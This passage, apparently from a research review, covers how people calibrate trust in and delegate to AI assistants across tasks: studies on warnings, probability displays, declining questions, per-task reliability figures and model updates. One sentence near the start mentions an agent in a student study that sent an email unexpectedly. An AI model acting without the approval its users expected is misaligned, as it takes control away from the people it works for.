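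The agent study also can't show how the tasks affected one another, because everyone did them in the same order and no group saw the agent perform differently. Students may have trusted the agent more with the email because it had found the deadline, and less on the three later tasks because it sent the email unexpectedly. The study suggests that beliefs about an agent's competence could carry over between tasks while the wish for control stays specific to each task.

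### General beliefs and single cases

In *Believing vs. Achieving* (March 2026), Spitzer and Holstein measured beliefs about an AI at two levels of detail within one task. They had 240 Americans decide whether to let the AI predict if a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first rated how good the AI was at this in general. For each of 12 cases, they then answered "How well is the AI suited to solve this task?" from 0 to 100% and chose whether to delegate. They never learned whether the AI was right.

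Among people who received no extra information, those who rated their general trust 10 points higher rated their trust in individual cases about 5 points higher. The difference was about 1 point among people who could look at charts of both the income data and the AI's accuracy for different groups. More detailed information may therefore help people judge cases individually.

Spitzer and Holstein conclude that general beliefs anchor judgements about individual cases. But they didn't vary those beliefs, so lasting optimism could explain the link. The general question was also about the same task as the cases, so we would expect similar answers. We can't tell from the experiment whether a belief about predicting incomes would affect trust in, say, translation.

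They also report an "AI optimism" bias, because people without extra information rated the AI about 10 points higher on the cases than in general. However, the general ratings came from agreement with three statements and the case ratings from a percentage slider, so the two may not be comparable. Average case ratings were also only 68% to 75%, depending on the group, while the AI was 77% accurate in testing, so the result does not mean that people overestimated the AI.

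Overall scores can also miss differences in what people have just seen. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, using five different sets of cases. The set people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their average trust in the individual assessments, but only 0.2% of the variation in a 30-item trust score for the system.

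That may have been sensible, because the researchers had already told participants how accurate the system was overall, and they never learned the right diagnoses. But a score that barely changes with the cases a person has just judged seems unlikely to show a smaller effect on a different task.

### Before and after seeing the answer

Researchers also need more than one measure of behaviour. In the question-answering game that Gor and colleagues studied, teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game. They still saw its suggestions in a later phase, where the humans gave the final answer. A team could therefore refuse to delegate to an AI because it answered too early, but still use its suggestions. A single rating of that team's trust in the AI would combine these two judgements.

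The AI's past record also seemed to matter much more before teams saw an answer than after. Its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they muted it. When teams revised their answers after seeing the AIs' suggestions, 54.8% of decisions followed agreement among the answers, 35.0% followed the team's own knowledge, and only 2.0% relied on an AI's reputation.

This is only indirect support for the earlier conjecture that carry-over should affect delegation more than adoption. An observer coded the reasons from recordings, so reputation may have influenced teams without anyone mentioning it. The tournaments also had only 23 human players.

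Teams also look much better at adopting answers than at delegating, but the two results use different standards. According to the published version by Gor and colleagues, teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.5% of the time. For delegation, only 9% of muting decisions came at the best possible moment, but that moment depends on how the AI will do on later questions, which no team could have known.

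### A design that could detect carry-over

In the experiment proposed earlier, half of the participants, chosen at random, would see the chatbot get 90% of its meal plans right, and the other half would see it get 50% right. Before seeing the chatbot correct any code, all participants would decide whether to delegate several code corrections to it and estimate its chance of success on them.

Random assignment would control for lasting optimism, and measuring trust in task B before participants get any feedback on it would capture the effect of task A before direct evidence weakens that effect.

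The table shows three possible results, using invented figures. Each figure is the difference in average trust between people who saw good work on task A and people who saw bad work on it.

| Carry-over | Gap in trust on A | Gap in trust on B | Gap in overall trust, if people think of their latest task, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| One fifth | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Complete | 30 | 30 | 30 |

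A researcher who asked only about overall trust would get 30 points each time. With separate ratings for each task, they could calculate the share of trust that carries over, using the ratio applied earlier to faulty machines.

Several details would make the results easier to interpret. Every correct answer should earn the same reward, so that stakes don't differ between tasks. The B requests should be ones people are undecided about delegating. Half the participants should delegate before giving any ratings, in case the rating questions influence their choices. For half of each group, the researchers should swap the tasks, varying the quality of the code and measuring trust in the meal plans.

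After making their delegation choices and ratings, participants could see the chatbot's answers to B, without learning which were right, and decide whether to adopt them. If the groups differed in delegation but not in adoption, carry-over would matter mainly when people delegate work without seeing the chatbot's answers.

An overall rating at the end would still be useful. If trust differed by 30 points on task A and not at all on task B, an overall gap of 30 points would suggest that people were thinking only of A, while a gap of 15 would suggest that they were averaging the two tasks.

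## What helps users fit their reliance to each task?

A helpful measure makes people rely on an assistant more where it does well and less where it does badly. Many measures only raise or lower trust on every task at once. In the earlier example, the assistant is right on 95% of A requests and 40% of B requests, and the user is right on 60% of each. Suppose the user starts by handing the assistant 60% of the requests of each kind.

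| What the user receives | A handed over | B handed over | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 64.5% |
| A general warning | 45% | 45% | 63.4% |
| A general reassurance | 75% | 75% | 65.6% |
| Information about each task | 75% | 45% | 68.6% |

The warning reduces over-reliance on B, but the user also hands over fewer A requests and ends up with fewer right answers. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would still count the warning as a success.

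### Warnings, probabilities and sources

Real warnings seem to have much the same problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures with 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The tasks were answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimating numbers from pictures. Each measure reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but the measures generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from this experiment that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior".

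The disclaimer was the same for every piece of advice, as on real chatbots, so it didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Showing a probability for each answer could help more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities agreed with 75.8% of its correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with more of the correct answers (84.2%) but recovered from fewer of the wrong ones (16.2%).

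Neither difference between the kinds of support was statistically significant (p = 0.055 for recovery and 0.21 for agreement). If both differences are real, the better display depends on the task. Showing probabilities raises the share of right answers by 21.3 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 8.4 points when the AI is right, so it produces more right answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 28% of the time. It would help on B and do slight harm on A.

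Showing sources can also lower trust without significantly changing how much people rely on the model. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers, with and without an interface that linked each claim to its evidence. They trusted the model less with the links (d = 0.44), but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. One suggested reason is that learning the interface took effort that could have gone into editing the text.

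### Information before delegation

*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the same income-prediction experiment described in the previous section, but covers accuracy instead of beliefs. The 240 participants could see charts of the income data, charts of the AI's accuracy for different groups, both, or neither.

Participants who saw both kinds of chart got 7.2 percentage points more cases right than those who saw neither, counting the AI's answers on delegated cases and their own on the rest. Income charts alone added 1.7 points and accuracy charts alone added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need to judge both their own ability and the AI's. This fits the worked example, where the best policy depended on how well the user would do alone.

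Participants with both kinds of chart delegated only about 0.7 more cases out of 12 than those with neither. The AI was roughly 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so delegating more would add about one point to overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to better choices about which cases to delegate. But the income charts may also have helped people answer the cases they kept, which would raise overall accuracy even if those choices were no better.

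Participants who saw both kinds of chart also reported more mental effort (0.29 points more on a five-point scale). They had only one task to learn about, while a chatbot user would need such information for dozens.

Telling people about a model's weaknesses can raise their trust in it. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues showed one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could change the AI's assessment. This group's trust in individual assessments averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in a group that saw no examples. A group that saw examples without the distortions averaged 71, so the distortions probably made little difference.

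Participants may have taken the openness as a good sign, but the experiment didn't test this. It also compared average trust, so it can't show whether people became better at doubting incorrect assessments. Their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they received no feedback.

### Estimating trust during use

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that kept two running scores, one for how much the user trusted it and one for how much trust it deserved. When the scores were too far apart, it displayed a warning or a reassurance. Fifteen people each used it for hiring, financial or legal work, for 144 steps in total. A hidden observer inserted faults and rated the chatbot's behaviour by hand.

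The chatbot's score started at 0.925, its language model's result on MMLU, a general exam covering many subjects. Participants' scores started between 0.54 and 0.75, based on a questionnaire. So in every session, the chatbot classified the user as too distrustful before it had done any work. The message for such users said that the system "performs well in general", which is the wrong thing to tell someone about to use it for a task it does badly.

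The warnings had little visible effect. When the scores suggested too much trust, a warning alone left the user's score unchanged in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between the user's score and the chatbot's in all six cases, but partly because the observer's ratings automatically raised the chatbot's score after a correction. The study had 15 people and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the warnings or corrections improved reliance. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about the class of task at hand, or giving no verdict until there is enough evidence.

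### AI that declines some questions

If the assistant in the worked example declined every B request, a user who always relies on it would end up following the best policy, even if they never noticed the difference between the tasks. Declining would do harm only if the user were worse at B than the assistant.

Real assistants can't identify all of their mistakes. Suppose this one declines half of the B requests it would get wrong and a tenth of those it would get right, and the user gets 60% of the declined requests right. About 56% of B will then be right, which is much better than the 40% if the assistant answered every request, but slightly worse than if the user did all of B themselves.

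When an AI declines some questions, this may also change how people treat the answers it does give. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two decisions in the middle. The researchers then measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
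|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016), although the drop in the second group could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the work less demanding when the AI sometimes declined. If the effect on acceptance depends on how expert people feel in a particular field, an AI that sometimes declines could make a pharmacist more willing to accept its advice about drugs but less willing to accept it about tenancy law.

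This experiment doesn't show whether declining helps people learn where an AI is weak, because the researchers withheld advice at random and all the advice was sound. An exploratory analysis suggests that the experts' extra acceptance came mainly when their first answer was wrong, as it should, but the difference from cases where it was right could easily be chance. All the decisions were about personal finance, so we don't know how declining a legal question would affect trust in a chatbot on grammar.

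### A reliability figure for each task

Several researchers have proposed showing users how reliable an assistant is at each kind of task. In the worked example, a user who saw these figures and knew their own accuracy could choose the best policy immediately. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of such a display with a multi-task assistant. One reason to test it before assuming it works is that charts of the AI's accuracy didn't help significantly on their own in the income experiment.

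*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested a different approach, having users help plan and carry out an AI agent's work on several everyday tasks. This sometimes improved the results, but it didn't reliably calibrate trust. Users tended to trust the agent, which was reasonable when its plan was good, but they didn't trust it less when the plan was poor.

Changing how the assistant presents itself is easier, but the evidence that it helps is also weak. Giving each room its own voice narrowed the trust gap between reliable and unreliable rooms instead of widening it. The "black box" description may have worked by lowering people's opinion of the AI.

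#### Who would supply the figures?

Developers can test their own models most easily, but they have a commercial reason to choose tasks the models do well on. Independent testers have less reason to do so, though their tests may not resemble a particular user's requests. Users can keep their own records of how often the assistant is right, but only for answers they can check.

Figures on quality may be useful even if they are incomplete. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people choose in a simulated market where some AI systems were poor, and varied how much information about quality the rules required. Hidden information harmed people's choices about adopting AI, and partial disclosure could improve them. But the experiment studied which systems people adopt, not which tasks they give to one system.

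#### How finely should it divide tasks?

Broad categories can hide large differences, as the label "coding" does, while narrow ones leave fewer results for each.

*LADDER* (2026) tested language models that can use tools, using each model's results on four questions in a subject to predict its results on the next four. These subject records predicted better than one overall accuracy figure in only two of six setups. Combining the subjects into four large groups didn't reliably help either, as the overall figure predicted best for four of five models.

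Four answers are weak evidence of an assistant's accuracy in a subject unless its accuracy varies a lot between subjects. Suppose an assistant averages 70%, with a spread of 10 points between subjects. The earlier formula for a limited number of answers gives four answers a weight of only 0.16. If all four are right, the best estimate for that subject is 70 + 0.16 × 30, or about 75%, so a display showing 100% would be badly misleading. If the spread were 25 points, the weight would be 0.54 and the estimate about 86%.

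Estimating accuracy in one category to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 80 graded answers when the true figure is near 70%. A display with 50 categories would need about 4,000 graded answers for every new model. Grading would be hardest for open-ended work, where users may need the figures most.

Even a precise accuracy figure may not apply to a particular user. Biswas and colleagues note that an assistant's accuracy also depends on the prompt, the context and the user's expertise. One alternative is to report results on similar cases instead of fixed categories. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), for example, the AI could assess its accuracy on the current decision and on decisions about similar people.

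Users also care about things other than accuracy. In *Assistant or Actor?*, students' wish to supervise the agent or verify its work didn't differ significantly between tasks, but they wanted to approve the email much more than any other task. An agent that asks before doing anything irreversible could meet that wish for approval without giving users any reliability figures.

### When an update makes the record out of date

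*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's advice about elderly patients. If an update makes the AI better on average but worse for those patients, her experience will mislead her.

Suppose an update to the assistant in the worked example lowers its accuracy on A from 95% to 85% and raises it on B from 40% to 75%. The assistant's average accuracy rises from 67.5% to 80%, but the average accuracy of a user who keeps relying on it only for A falls from 77.5% to 72.5%.

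Researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the update in the example introduces errors only on A, its score is 93% (125/135) for all requests but 89% (85/95) for the A requests this user hands over. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore uses each user's own history to adjust a model. Developers can raise compatibility by penalizing new mistakes during training, but this probably makes the new model less accurate overall.

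Users who give too much weight to an assistant's past record can be slow to adjust after an update. For example, a user might have seen the assistant get 40 of 100 B requests right before an update raised its accuracy to 75%. If they simply add new results to the old record, they will need to check about 133 more answers before their estimate reaches 60%, the level at which the assistant is worth using. If they know about the update and count the old record as only ten answers, they will need to check about 13.

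A notice that the model has changed could help users adjust their reliance, but people tend to assume that updates are improvements. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested a way to correct that assumption. In the experiment, 280 people gave feedback to an agent playing a simple grid game. After each of five updates, most participants watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep.

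Some people watched the two agents on the board where they had given feedback, while others watched them on a board chosen because the agents' scores differed most there. When an update had made the agent worse across 18 boards, people who saw the chosen board made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the feedback board. They were also slightly better at recognizing helpful updates, so seeing the chosen board didn't just make them more suspicious. Of the measures here, this one has the clearest evidence that it helps people tell good from bad.

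Showing users the most striking difference between two versions of an assistant may still not help them decide which tasks to give it. When an update had improved the agent on the feedback board, people who watched that board recognized the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who watched the board chosen to show the most striking difference. A chatbot developer could instead show one contrasting example for each kind of request, but would first have to test both versions on every kind. Solomon and colleagues tested only one game, and participants could watch the score, whereas someone comparing two travel plans may not know which is better.
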